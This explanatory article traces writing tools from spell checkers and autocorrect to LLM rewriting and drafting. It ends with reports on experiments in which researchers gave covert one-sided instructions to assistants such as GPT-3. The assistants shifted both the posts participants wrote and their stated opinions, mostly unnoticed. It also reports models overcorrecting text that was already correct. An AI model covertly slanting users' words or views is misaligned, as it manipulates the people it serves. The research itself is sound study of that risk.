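# How writing tools moved from correcting errors to shaping what people say

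## What correcting, predicting, rewriting and drafting tools do

Writing tools are programs that change a person's words, or supply new ones, while the person writes. The oldest kind in common use is the spell checker, which compares each typed word with a stored list and flags any that are missing from it. Newer kinds finish a sentence, change the tone of a paragraph or write a message from a one-line request. Many of these use a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its output.

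A spell checker has little obvious effect on anyone's opinions, but a tool that supplies the next phrase or the whole post may add something the writer would not have said. Researchers now study how often this happens and whether it changes what writers believe as well as what they publish.

The tools fall into four kinds. *Correction* removes errors, either through a spell checker, which flags a word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it, or through *autocorrect*, which replaces a word without the writer confirming each change. *Predictive text* suggests the next words or phrases, which the writer may accept or ignore. *Rewriting* replaces text the writer has already written, for grammar, tone, length or general "improvement". *Drafting* produces new text from a short instruction, a rating or some notes.

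### One post, four tools

Take an invented case. A parent wants to comment on a school's online forum and types:

> I think AI could definately help some kids with maths, but teh school should try it in one class first.

Autocorrect turns "teh" into "the" and "definately" into "definitely". Two words change and the view stays put. (With bad luck the software picks "defiantly", a common miscorrection of that misspelling.)

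Now suppose predictive text offers "students learn more effectively" after the word "help". The parent accepts it with a keypress and finishes the sentence: "I think AI could definitely help students learn more effectively, but the school should try it in one class first." The claim is now about students in general instead of some kids, and learning instead of maths. The parent read and accepted the phrase, but would probably never have typed it.

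Next the parent presses a button for more confident wording, and the tool returns "AI can help students learn more effectively, and a one-class trial is the perfect place to start." This version removes the hedges "I think" and "could", along with the word "but". The parent had made the trial a condition of their support, but the new version presents it as the first step of a plan.

Instead of typing out a post, the parent could ask the tool for "a post in favour of AI at our school". The tool writes, "AI is a fantastic opportunity for our children. It will make lessons more engaging and give teachers time to teach. Let's embrace it!" The parent does favour AI, but the post lacks their caution because the instruction didn't mention it.

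None of this is inevitable, since a rewriting tool could keep every hedge, and the draft would probably have included the trial if the instruction had mentioned it. But each step from correcting to drafting gives the software a wider choice of words, and four features of the tools account for most of the difference.

| Tool | Outside standard of error | Text affected | Who starts the change | Automatic or offered |
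|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | A dictionary | One word | Writer or software | Offered |
| Autocorrect | Mostly a dictionary | One word | Software | Automatic, with undo |
| Predictive text | None | A word to a sentence | Software | Offered |
| Rewriting | Some for grammar, none for tone | A sentence to the whole text | Usually the writer | Usually offered |
| Drafting | None | The whole text | Usually the writer | Offered |

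The most important difference among these tools is whether their changes can be checked against an agreed standard. Anyone can check the spelling of "definately" in a dictionary, but whether a sentence is too blunt is a matter of preference. A tool that softens the sentence may therefore reflect a preference the writer doesn't share.

Tools that change more text don't always give the writer less control, so it is misleading to rank the four kinds on a simple scale from harmless to risky. Autocorrect changes the least text but acts without being asked. Drafting replaces all of the text, but the writer requested it and can read the result before sending. A writer can lose track of what the text says either by missing a small change or by approving a large one too quickly.

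### From spell checkers to rewriting buttons

In 1961, the computer scientist Les Earnest built a spell checker with a list of 10,000 common English words into a handwriting-recognition program, according to his account in the history that accompanies Ispell, a later Unix spell checker. Ralph Gorin, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote SPELL, which checked ordinary documents, in 1971.

The spelling checker *SPELL* (Gorin, 1974) left nearly every decision to the user. It stopped at each word missing from its dictionary, displayed the line and waited for a command. The user could accept the word, add it to the dictionary or type a replacement. When the program found exactly one likely correction, it displayed "I guess" and the word, and the user typed C to approve. After that, it corrected the same misspelling automatically and printed a notice each time. This was an early form of autocorrect.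 Later versions mostly dropped its two safeguards, the user's initial approval and the notice of each correction.

Microsoft introduced AutoCorrect in Word 6.0 in 1993, according to Neowin's *Thank Microsoft for autocorrect*. The patent for the feature, *Autocorrecting text typed into a word processing document* (Rayson, Hachamovitch and colleagues), contrasts it with older software that expanded an abbreviation only when the user pressed a function key. AutoCorrect acted when the user typed the space or punctuation mark that ended the word. Microsoft supplied a starting list of replacements, which turned "teh" into "the" and "recieve" into "receive". The list also turned "incl" into "include", although "incl" is not a misspelling and someone who types it may well mean "including". Users could undo a replacement or edit the list. A later Microsoft patent, *System and method for automatically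 correcting a misspelled word* (Fein, Hachamovitch and Walfish, 2000), describes a spell checker that generated the replacement itself, so an error could be corrected even if nobody had anticipated it.

Ordinary spell checking became harder to ignore in the same years. According to Microsoft's *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles* (2026), users of early Word had to start the check themselves and wait while it ran. A version that ran when the user paused was so disruptive that many people switched it off. The programmer Tony Krueger then made the checker work unobtrusively and immediately underline doubtful words with a red squiggle, as Word has done since its 1995 edition. Writers now saw possible errors without starting a check, though they still chose the corrections.

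On mobile phones, T9, which Tegic released in 1997, let people type on a keypad with three or four letters to a key. The user pressed each key once, and T9 displayed the most likely word for that sequence. Pressing 4663 gave "good", but the same keys spell "home", and the user had to press another key to see the alternatives. "Are you home?" could therefore go out as "Are you good?" The sequence 735328 spells both "select" and "reject". T9 is known as predictive text, but it also resembles autocorrect, because its first choice stood unless the user changed it. When Apple (2007) announced the iPhone, it combined prediction and correction, promising a touch keyboard "predictive to prevent and correct mistakes".

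Email tools brought longer suggestions. *Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015) introduced Google's Smart Reply, which put up to three ready-made answers under an incoming message. For emails that needed only a quick response, Miklós wrote, "it can take care of the thinking", which goes well beyond correcting spelling. Smart Reply falls between prediction and drafting, because it gives the user a complete message without being asked. Smart Compose followed in May 2018. It suggested whole sentences as the user typed, from the greeting to the closing, and the user pressed the Tab key to accept one (Korosec, 2018, *Google’s New ‘Smart Compose’ Feature Will Use AI to Write Emails*). It built on Smart Reply's technology but also worked on new messages (Wu, 2018, *Smart Compose*).

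Rewriting and drafting now often share a button. In January 2026 Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that everyone could use Help Me Write, previously a paid feature, to polish emails or draft them from scratch. However, Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* limits the feature to the United States for personal accounts without a qualifying plan. A companion tool, Proofread, is named for correcting errors but makes suggestions "beyond spelling and grammar for conciseness, tone, and style".

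### The Cupertino effect

Even a tool that only corrects spelling can change what a writer says. In the best-known case, some older spell checkers contained "co-operation" but not "cooperation", so they flagged the unhyphenated word and suggested "Cupertino", a city in California. OUPblog's *When Spellcheckers Attack* (2007), by the lexicographer Ben Zimmer, found dozens of examples in documents from the United Nations, the European Union and NATO. One quoted a German NATO officer as saying, "The Cupertino with our Italian comrades proved to be very fruitful." An EU committee proposed "stimulating cross-border Cupertino".

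Language Log's *Cupertinos in the spotlight* explains that EU translators named the Cupertino effect, and Word Spy's *Cupertino effect* traces the term in print to September 2000. Accounts differ slightly on the mechanism, though in both, "Cupertino" was the easiest word to accept. Zimmer describes it as the first suggestion, while Revealing Errors' *The Cupertino Effect* (2008) describes it as the only one, which people accepted in haste.

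*Spellchecking by computer* describes two ways spell checkers fail. They flag correct words, and they miss wrong ones. Most false alarms come from obscure words and proper names, and no dictionary can hold every name. A false alarm is harmless unless the writer accepts the suggested replacement, as happened in Zimmer's other examples. A California lawyer's Latin phrase *sua sponte* ("of one's own accord") reached a court as "sea sponge", and Reuters turned Pakistan's Muttahida Quami Movement into the Muttonhead Quail Movement.

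Readers can laugh at those errors and work out what the writer meant, but a less absurd substitution is more worrying because they may not notice it. In October 2005, a *New York Times* review of Stephen Colbert's new programme credited the comedian with the word "trustiness". He had coined "truthiness", which means roughly the opposite, but a reader who had missed the show had no way to spot the error. Zimmer inferred that Word had caused it, because the program's first suggestion for "truthiness" was "trustiness". The evidence is circumstantial, but it would explain an otherwise odd slip.

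When "Cupertino" appeared in place of "cooperation", the spell checker had determined which error the writer made. Carelessness alone doesn't explain why so many careful institutions made the same mistake, since nobody types "Cupertino" by accident when trying to type "cooperation". One commenter on Zimmer's post argued that a spell checker can't lead anyone astray and blamed people who don't proofread. The commenter was partly right, because writers did make the final decision about the text.

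Another commenter, a sub-editor at a British magazine, kept finding American spellings in copy from British writers and blamed American dictionaries in their spell checkers. A third replied that "-ize" endings are good British usage too, and that British editions of Word were wrong to "correct" them. These are anecdotes, but they show a weakness in the idea of an outside standard, because what counts as an error depends on which dictionary somebody has picked.

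### Default wording and nudges

*Default wording* means the words that appear if the writer does nothing, or the words that take the least effort to accept. "Good" was the default for 4663 on a phone keypad. A sentence the writer can accept by pressing Tab is also default wording, since typing a different one takes longer.

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that alters what people choose without removing any option. For example, a canteen nudges its customers if it sells more fruit by moving it to eye level. Default wording can work the same way. Someone shown three suggested replies can still write their own, but if the suggestions make an agreeable answer more likely, they are a nudge, whether or not the company intended it.

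A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a nudge has occurred. According to internal Google data reported by Fortune (2026), 70% of the business users of Help Me Write took its suggestion. Those users may have got wording they would not otherwise have chosen, or roughly what they were about to type, only sooner.

### Style, expressed opinion and held opinion

Claims that writing tools "change what people say" conflate three outcomes. The first is a change in *style*, such as replacing "kids" with "students". The second is a change in *expressed opinion*, the view a text conveys to its readers. The third is a change in *held opinion*, the view a person reports when asked separately from the text.

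The opinion the parent expresses can change while the opinion the parent holds stays the same. For example, the parent might publish "Let's embrace it!" and then tell a survey that the school should still start with one class. Readers of the forum would then see more enthusiasm than the parent feels. If the survey answer also becomes more enthusiastic, the parent's held opinion has changed too, and that change may outlast the post.

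Edits to style can also change the opinion a text expresses. An editor may cut "I think" and "could" to tighten a sentence, but the cuts also make its claim stronger. Fortune reported that Gmail's newer suggestions draw on past emails to match a user's usual greetings and sign-offs. A reply can sound exactly like its sender and still take a position the sender doesn't hold.

To find out whether a tool caused any of these changes, researchers need to know what people would have written or believed without it. Comparing users with non-users can mislead, since people who like AI may be more likely to use an AI tool. In a *randomized experiment*, chance decides which participants get the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. The *control group* writes without the tool, or with a neutral version of it, for comparison. An *effect size* measures the difference between the groups,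 either in the units of the question, such as half a point on a seven-point scale of agreement, or relative to how much people's answers vary anyway.

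## How the tools choose the words they offer

Correcting a misspelling also requires estimating what the writer meant to write. Spelling software used probabilities to do this long before language models drafted whole emails.

### Guessing the intended word

The classic method of spelling correction treats a misspelling as a correct word garbled on the way to the screen, as a bad telephone line garbles a voice. Engineers call such a line a *noisy channel*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, trace the method to teams at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM around 1990.

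Given a typed string *x*, the program looks for the word *w* that the writer most probably intended. Nobody can measure that probability, P(*w* | *x*), directly, but Bayes' rule breaks it into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(*w* | *x*) = P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*) / P(*x*)

P(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so the program leaves it out and picks the *w* with the highest P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*). P(*w*) is the probability of the word, preferably in that context, estimated from counts in a large collection of text. P(*x* | *w*) is the probability that someone who meant *w* would type *x*, estimated from records of real typing errors.

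Suppose someone types "two of thew". "Thew" is an obscure word for muscle, so a checker that only consulted a dictionary might let it pass. The example comes from O'Reilly's *Spelling Correction*, a book chapter by the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Jurafsky and Martin work it through with Google's counts of word sequences:

| Intended word | Chance of this word after "two of" | Chance of typing "thew" for it | Product, times 100 million |
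|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.48 | 0.000007 | 333 |
| thew | 0.0000000995 | 0.95 | 9.45 |
| thaw | 0.00000021 | 0.001 | 0.0209 |
| threw | 0.00000089 | 0.000008 | 0.000713 |
| Thwe | 0.0000000052 | 0.000003 | 0.00000156 |

"The" comes out about 35 times as likely as "thew." People who mean "the" type "thew" only about seven times in a million, but "the" follows "two of" almost half the time and "thew" hardly ever does. The 0.95 comes from assuming that people mistype one word in 20. If a more careful typist made every kind of error proportionally less often, "thew" would become the likelier word once their error rate dropped below about one word in 670.

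Neighbouring words help a program choose the right correction. Another of the textbook's examples contains the phrase "versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". On single-word frequencies, "across" scores higher than "actress", by 2.8 to 2.7. But "actress" is about 210 times as likely as "across" to appear between "versatile" and "whose", so a program that considers the neighbouring words chooses "actress".

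### Why rare names and dialect words lose

Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce a real word, as in "leaving in about fifteen minuets". A program can catch these errors only if it also checks words that are in the dictionary, which puts rare words at risk because they get low scores.

Thwe, in the last row of the table, is a family name. Suppose a Ms Thwe types it correctly after the same two words, and that "Thwe" is as likely a slip for "the" as "thew" is. Her name scores 0.49 on the table's scale and "the" still scores 333, so the formula rates "the" nearly 700 times as likely and replaces her correctly spelled name. Most people who type those letters probably did mean "the", but the formula gets Ms Thwe's name wrong because it estimates what she meant from what everyone else writes.

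Dialect words lose out to more common words for the same reason. The Scottish word "outwith", meaning "outside", is one letter away from "outwit", and it will be rare in a text collection with few Scottish writers, however common it is in the writer's town. Some words aren't in the dictionary at all. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Ahmad and Kondrak found in 2005 that a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the distinct words in a set of web searches. The missing words included "pics" and "mallorca".

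Engineers have added several brakes. Google's 2009 system never changed numbers or single letters, and it replaced a typed word only if the best candidate beat it by a set margin:

log P(*w* | *x*) − log P(*x* | *x*) > θ

In the "thew" example the difference is about 3.6 in natural logarithms, so with θ set to 4 the program would leave the word alone. With a higher θ, it leaves more rare words alone but misses more real errors. Some programs also decide separately whether to replace a word automatically or only flag it. Phones can learn names from the user's address book, which helps Ms Thwe and her friends but not a stranger who writes to her.

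### From the next word to the whole reply

Next-word prediction uses P(*w*) without the error model, because the writer hasn't typed anything to correct. Based on the textbook's figures, the top suggestion after "two of" would be "the", with a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.0014 for "them". According to *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (2026), early phone systems relied mainly on word lists and frequencies, while more recent ones use statistical and neural models. Larger languages get these features first, and the extra effort of typing without them may push bilingual speakers towards the majority language.

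A misspelled word is strong evidence of what the writer meant, since most of its letters are usually right. When a tool predicts the next word, its only evidence of the writer's meaning is the earlier text, so it depends much more on what other people tend to write next.

Google's Smart Reply applied this approach to whole messages, as *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes. A small neural network first estimated how likely the recipient was to answer from a phone. Suggestions appeared only if the estimate passed a threshold, which happened for about 11% of messages. A larger network then scored each possible reply by its probability given the incoming email, which it calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's words in sequence.

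Google restricted the larger network to a prepared set of replies, compiled from sentences that many users had written, and tried to keep out replies such as "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Software grouped the replies by meaning, and human raters checked the groups.

As early as 2016, Smart Reply did not always offer the most probable replies, because they were too much alike. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nearly all of the top ten were versions of yes. The system never offered two replies with the same meaning, and if the leading candidates included positive replies but no negative ones, it put a negative reply in third place. The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". Kannan and colleagues wanted "to give the user a real choice". *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017)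 describes a similar rule in a later version.

Google judged Smart Reply by its *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts real text, and by how often people used it. Its perplexity was 17, which means about the same uncertainty as choosing each word from 17 equally likely ones. An older kind of model scored 31.4. Kannan and colleagues called use the most important measure, and people used the system for 10% of replies on mobile devices. Showing the three top-scoring replies without the variety rules cut the click-through rate by about 7.5% in relative terms.

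They also thought it might help to show suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does little harm. It plausibly takes up little screen space and computing time, but the argument also depends on ignored suggestions having no effect on what people type instead. Experiments on smart replies can test this.

Google used about 8 billion English messages to train and test Smart Compose, its sentence-completion tool (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). The model predicted each word from the text so far, the subject line, any previous email, the date and the user's location settings. If the previous email contained "Tuesday is great!" and the user typed "I will work on T", it suggested "Tuesday".

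The system used *beam search* to find a phrase. It kept a handful of promising continuations, extended each with its most likely next words, and discarded all but the best. It then displayed the top-scoring phrase only if its confidence score, the log probability adjusted for length, passed a threshold. Google set the threshold according to how often it wanted suggestions to appear, so what counted as confident was partly a product decision. The company also excluded some words from suggestions, including gendered pronouns.

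The main offline test, ExactMatch, measured how often a suggestion was identical to what the person had written. One version matched 85% of the time for one-word suggestions, but only 32% for five-word suggestions. So about two-thirds of the five-word phrases the system was confident enough to show differed from the writer's words. Many were probably just as good, but anyone who accepted one would have sent a different sentence.

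Google replaced personal names and infrequent words with placeholders before training, which made the general model worse at suggesting them. It partly made up for this with a small model of each user's sent mail, blended with the general one:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

In offline tests, α = 0.4 worked best. On one test account, the general model completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group?", while the blend suggested "artcompose?". Personalization raised click-through by about 6% and ExactMatch by about 10%, both in relative terms.

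### A current phone keyboard

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) still treats Smart Reply and Smart Compose as the two main approaches to suggesting text in email. Phone keyboards now combine more functions than either. *Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the functions in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. One reinterprets taps, because people hit the wrong letter about 8% to 9% of the time on a touchscreen. Others correct the current word, complete it, predict the next one, revise words already entered or underline possible errors.

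Proofread, which shares its name with the Gmail feature, supplements these. The user types quickly and carelessly, then taps once to have a language model on Google's servers correct the whole sentence or paragraph. To train it, Google took clean sentences and added simulated typing errors such as missing letters, double taps and hits on neighbouring keys. It ran the results through the keyboard's existing corrections and trained the model to fix the errors that remained.

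Even this kind of correction can involve guessing at content. One training example begins "Good Moning! hey si". The data contain two acceptable corrections, one addressed to "sir" and the other to "sister", and only the sender knows which is right.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

When a tool corrects whole sentences, its designers have to decide how far a correction should go. According to *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), early systems in *grammatical error correction*, the research field behind such tools, fixed errors such as wrong articles and prepositions for people learning English, and later ones corrected whole phrases and sentences.

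*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) distinguishes a *minimal edit*, which makes only the changes needed to remove an error, from a *fluency edit*, which also tries to make the text sound like a native speaker's. For example, a minimal edit of the invented sentence "I am agree that AI can helps some kids" gives "I agree that AI can help some kids," while a fluency edit might give "I agree that AI can benefit some children."

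*JFLEG* (2017), a collection of sentences with fluent corrections, argues that minimal edits are artificially restrictive and can leave a sentence that no native speaker would write. That matters to someone applying for a job in a second language. Supporters of minimal edits are often thinking of teaching, where the aim is to help learners revise their own errors while keeping their meaning. They also consider a wrong change worse than a missed error, and the standard tests score systems on that basis. Fluency edits also can't be checked against an outside standard, as spelling can be checked against a dictionary.

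The dispute extends to scoring, because measures differ in what they count as a good correction, as *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains. A common measure called ERRANT compares a system's edits with those of a human annotator. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, object that this penalizes good rewrites. Across 12 correction systems, they found a correlation of 0.386 between ERRANT's scores and human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they added two sets of fluent corrections by people, the correlation fell to −0.576, meaning that ERRANT tended to give higher scores to corrections the judges rated lower.

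With only 14 entries, two unusual ones can change a correlation substantially, and a measure based on rank order changed less, from 0.364 to −0.130. Still, both measures fell, and the objection seems partly right, since people do value fluent corrections that score poorly when edits are counted. But the judges, who had not written the sentences, could compare each correction with the original but not ask the author what it meant.

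Ryu and colleagues offer a replacement that scores grammar, faithfulness to the source and fluency. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.976 when the fluent corrections were included. They trained it on 2,400 comparisons in which three language models all chose the same correction as better, so its scores partly reflect those models' choices.

### How much language models overcorrect

*Overcorrection* means changing text that was already correct. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) measured it in seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using essays by English learners. In the simplest condition, they told each model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy the sentence if it had none.

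They scored the results by *precision*, the share of a model's edits that matched the annotators' edits, and *recall*, the share of the annotators' edits that the model made. With the plain instruction, precision was often below 45%, meaning that more than half of the model's edits were ones the annotators had not made. The models swapped synonyms, polished style and rephrased clauses that had nothing wrong with them.

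Better instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision from about 53% to 74% on a separate test set. Karpo and Chernodub banned paraphrasing, listed 25 permitted types of correction, gave eight examples and sent several sentences at a time. A further revised prompt raised precision to 82%, level with the best specially trained single model. Much of the overcorrection therefore came from a vague request. In the first round of tests, however, simply demanding minimal edits lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points, so more real errors went uncorrected.

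Ordinary users are more likely to type a vague request than a precise one. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to represent an everyday assistant and says that such models, when asked simply to correct grammar, routinely mix necessary fixes with "subjective fluency edits".

The precision figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a valid correction counts as a mistake if it differs from the annotator's or fixes an error the annotator missed. Staruch and colleagues discovered by accident how often annotators miss errors. They asked a Llama model only to tidy the spacing in the reference answers of a standard dataset, and it changed the wording in 6.5% of them. They checked those changes by hand and found about 81% necessary, so they estimate that at least 5% of the reference answers were wrong.

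The amount of editing also depends on how many sentences the software sends to the model at once. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, left 43.8% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 80.7% when it received 120 together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 33.8% to 50.5%. Leaving more sentences unchanged isn't always better. About 69% of the sentences in the same collection's training portion contain errors, so Qwen3-8B must have missed many in the larger batches. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that models make fewer stylistic changes when their attention is spread over many sentences, but they have not tested this.

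Staruch and colleagues say that models change correct sentences because learning to predict text and learning to follow instructions both favour fluent output. A correct but slightly awkward sentence is less probable than a smooth one. To counter this, they included correct sentences paired with identical copies in the training data, to teach the model to return a sentence like "Alice has a cat" unchanged. A model trained only on sentences with errors had a precision of 60.7%. Including the dataset's correct sentences raised it to 69.0%, and adding more raised it to 71.4%, while recall fell from 58.8% to 53.4%.

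### Rewriting generates every word again

A spell checker replaces one word and leaves the rest of the document as it was. A rewriting tool usually combines the user's text with an instruction, such as "make this more confident", and sends both to a language model. The model generates a new passage one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the instruction, the original text and the tokens generated so far. Even words that look unchanged have therefore been generated again. Models can copy text very accurately, but nothing in this process guarantees that the writer's words will be kept.

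Gboard's Proofread saves time by treating the user's own words as a draft and keeping them only where they match what the model would have produced. For "Two teams I coach win championship this year!", the model checks several positions at once and finds that it would also have produced "Two teams I coach". It would then have produced "won" instead of "win", so the software discards the draft from "win" onward and the model continues the sentence. This method cuts the typical delay from 314 to 191 milliseconds.

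Developers can instead build tools that keep edits local and easy to trace, as in older correction software. In *CLFEC* (2026), which covers proofreading of professional Chinese writing, the model has to identify the exact passage to change. A separate program rejects the edit unless that passage appears exactly once in the source.

Training on preferences adds another influence. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and developers adjust the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Google used a variant for Proofread in which a language model replaced the human raters. It rewarded corrections that had no grammatical errors and kept the meaning of a reference sentence. Liu and colleagues report these results on a set of examples labelled by people:

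| Share of outputs | Before reward training | After reward training | With a stronger penalty for drifting from the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of errors, with the same meaning as the reference | 84.68% | 85.56% | 84.76% |
| Containing a grammatical error | 9.68% | 5.68% | 8.88% |
| Differing in meaning from the reference | 10.60% | 11.52% | 10.96% |
| Identical to the reference | 39.16% | 32.20% | 39.08% |

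Reward training removed about four in ten of the outputs with grammatical errors. Although the reward also covered meaning, changes of meaning rose slightly, by less than one percentage point, which could be noise. The wording also matched the reference less often. This drop was larger, although some of it will be harmless variation. Liu and colleagues suggest that meaning is harder to optimize than grammar because it is more subjective. The stronger penalty restored the wording but brought back most of the errors.

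Proofread had a reference sentence to match, but a button for more confident wording has no single right answer, so its results depend more on what raters like. Separate tests examine whether such rewrites also shift the writer's opinion. When drafting, the model has even less of the user's text to preserve. The parent who asked for "a post in favour of AI at our school" supplied nine words, and the model filled in the rest from patterns in its training.

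### From intended words to accepted ones

The noisy-channel formula explicitly targets the word the writer meant. Later tools are increasingly designed to offer what users accept or raters prefer. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google used acceptance data in designing a mobile correction model. Models that did well on the company's test sentences did not always do well with users. The team therefore collected results from live trials of ten models, including how often users clicked on corrections and accepted them. It then reweighted the test sentences so that the test scores would better predict those results.

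The weights favoured sentences that resembled what people type on their phones. Zhang and colleagues used them to select about half of their artificial training examples, which they combined with older data. In a live trial, the new model improved measures such as click-through and acceptance by a relative 2.47% to 7.18%. A 5% relative gain would raise an acceptance rate of 40% to 42%. The corrections may well have been better, but as with Gmail's Help Me Write, acceptance alone doesn't show whether people got the words they intended.

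Old and new tools overlap, however. Older spell checkers also learned from what users accepted. Jurafsky and Martin note that programs can add a word to the dictionary when a user rejects its correction, and that researchers were learning corrections from search logs by 2004. Smart Reply learned from replies that people had written, but Google judged it mainly by how often people used its suggestions. Newer tools are also still designed to take account of what the writer intended. Even the 2025 model was trained to recover a clean sentence from a damaged one, and acceptance affected only which sentences it was trained on.

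The choice of target matters most when the writer has no exact words in mind. A writer who types "teh" almost certainly means "the", and will accept the correction for that reason. But if the writer pauses after "I think AI could help", they may accept any of several endings, and the software records the same acceptance for each.

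## Experiments with deliberately slanted suggestions

When a writer would accept any of several endings to a sentence, whoever configures the software has some influence over which one they use. To measure that influence, researchers have built writing tools that deliberately favour one side of an issue, assigned them to people at random and compared the resulting texts. Some have also asked the writers afterwards for their own views on the issue. The slant is artificial, but the researchers know its direction in advance, so they can check whether the texts and opinions shift in that direction.

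### Restaurant reviews on a phone keyboard

The forerunner of these experiments was about restaurant reviews. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) trained a phone keyboard on Yelp reviews. Online reviews lean positive, so they balanced the training data with equal numbers of reviews at each star rating.

The suggestions still tended to be positive. The researchers simulated retyping existing reviews and asked people to compare the keyboard's suggested phrases with what the reviewers had written. At the beginnings of sentences, people judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions were not clearly more positive or negative. The cause is uncertain, but even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases such as "a friend recommended this to me".

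Arnold and colleagues then deliberately slanted the suggestions. At each point in a review, the software generated 400 candidate phrases and estimated how likely each was to come from a five-star or a one-star review. It swapped the most probable phrases for more positive or more negative ones, but only if the replacement was at least about a third as probable in that context. Without this limit, the suggestions were sometimes ungrammatical or irrelevant, and people in early trials ignored them.

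Thirty-eight people each reviewed four restaurants they had visited, after first giving each one a star rating. They wrote two reviews with positive suggestions from the keyboard and two with negative ones. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, a difference about three-quarters as large as the one associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating.

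The writers also rated the restaurants again after each review. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.1 with the negative one, a difference that could be due to chance. The writers gave more praise with the positive keyboard, but there was no clear evidence that they liked the restaurants more, although an experiment with 38 people could easily have missed a small change of opinion.

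Negative content didn't differ significantly between the keyboards. But the experiment barely tested negative suggestions, because even the "negative" keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so it's unclear from the results whether the positive keyboard increased praise or the "negative" one reduced it.

Writers left more favourable comments about the positive keyboard. One noticed its influence: "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing."

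### An assistant with a view on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested slanted suggestions on the question of whether social media is good for society. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion on the question and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone (507 people), with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media (508), or with one whose suggestions criticized it (491).

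The assistant used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the Tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

The slant came from instructions that the participants never saw. Before sending their text to GPT-3, the software added a request to explain why social media was good, or bad, for society. When participants argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 still tended to continue their argument, so the team inserted another instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the intended side. Independent judges found that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 then suggested supported that side, compared with 62% when it had to finish a sentence the participant had begun.

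The judges also labelled the participants' own sentences. People who wrote alone criticized social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as those writing alone to write a sentence of praise, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to write a critical one. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the percentages probably rose by less than double. Doubling the odds would raise praise from 28% to about 44%, and criticism from 38% to about 55%.

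Writing with an assistant changed the content of the posts more than their structure. People who wrote alone tended to begin with the benefits of social media and end with the drawbacks. Those who had an assistant tended to keep that order, but from the first sentence their posts leaned towards the view its suggestions supported.

After the writing task, participants answered the survey question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size, *d*, which measures the shift in answers relative to their usual spread, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. For the opinions in the posts, *d* was about 0.5. People's own opinions therefore shifted less than half as much as the opinions in their posts, which suggests that some people published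 a stronger view than they held.

Having an assistant can't by itself explain these results, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. Most participants also didn't let the software write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Another 25% of sentences combined the participant's words with the model's, and 11.5% came entirely from suggestions. About one participant in four accepted nothing, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

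Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who probably agreed with their assistant, only 10% denied that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among those who probably disagreed, 30% denied it, but more than half still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The question is an imperfect test of whether people noticed the slant, since a person can find a one-sided argument reasonable. But participants also reported little influence on themselves. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

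### Five more topics and newer models

That experiment used a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, and many people have mixed feelings about its topic, social media. Four of the five researchers later worked on a larger study with newer models and more divisive topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led the study, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

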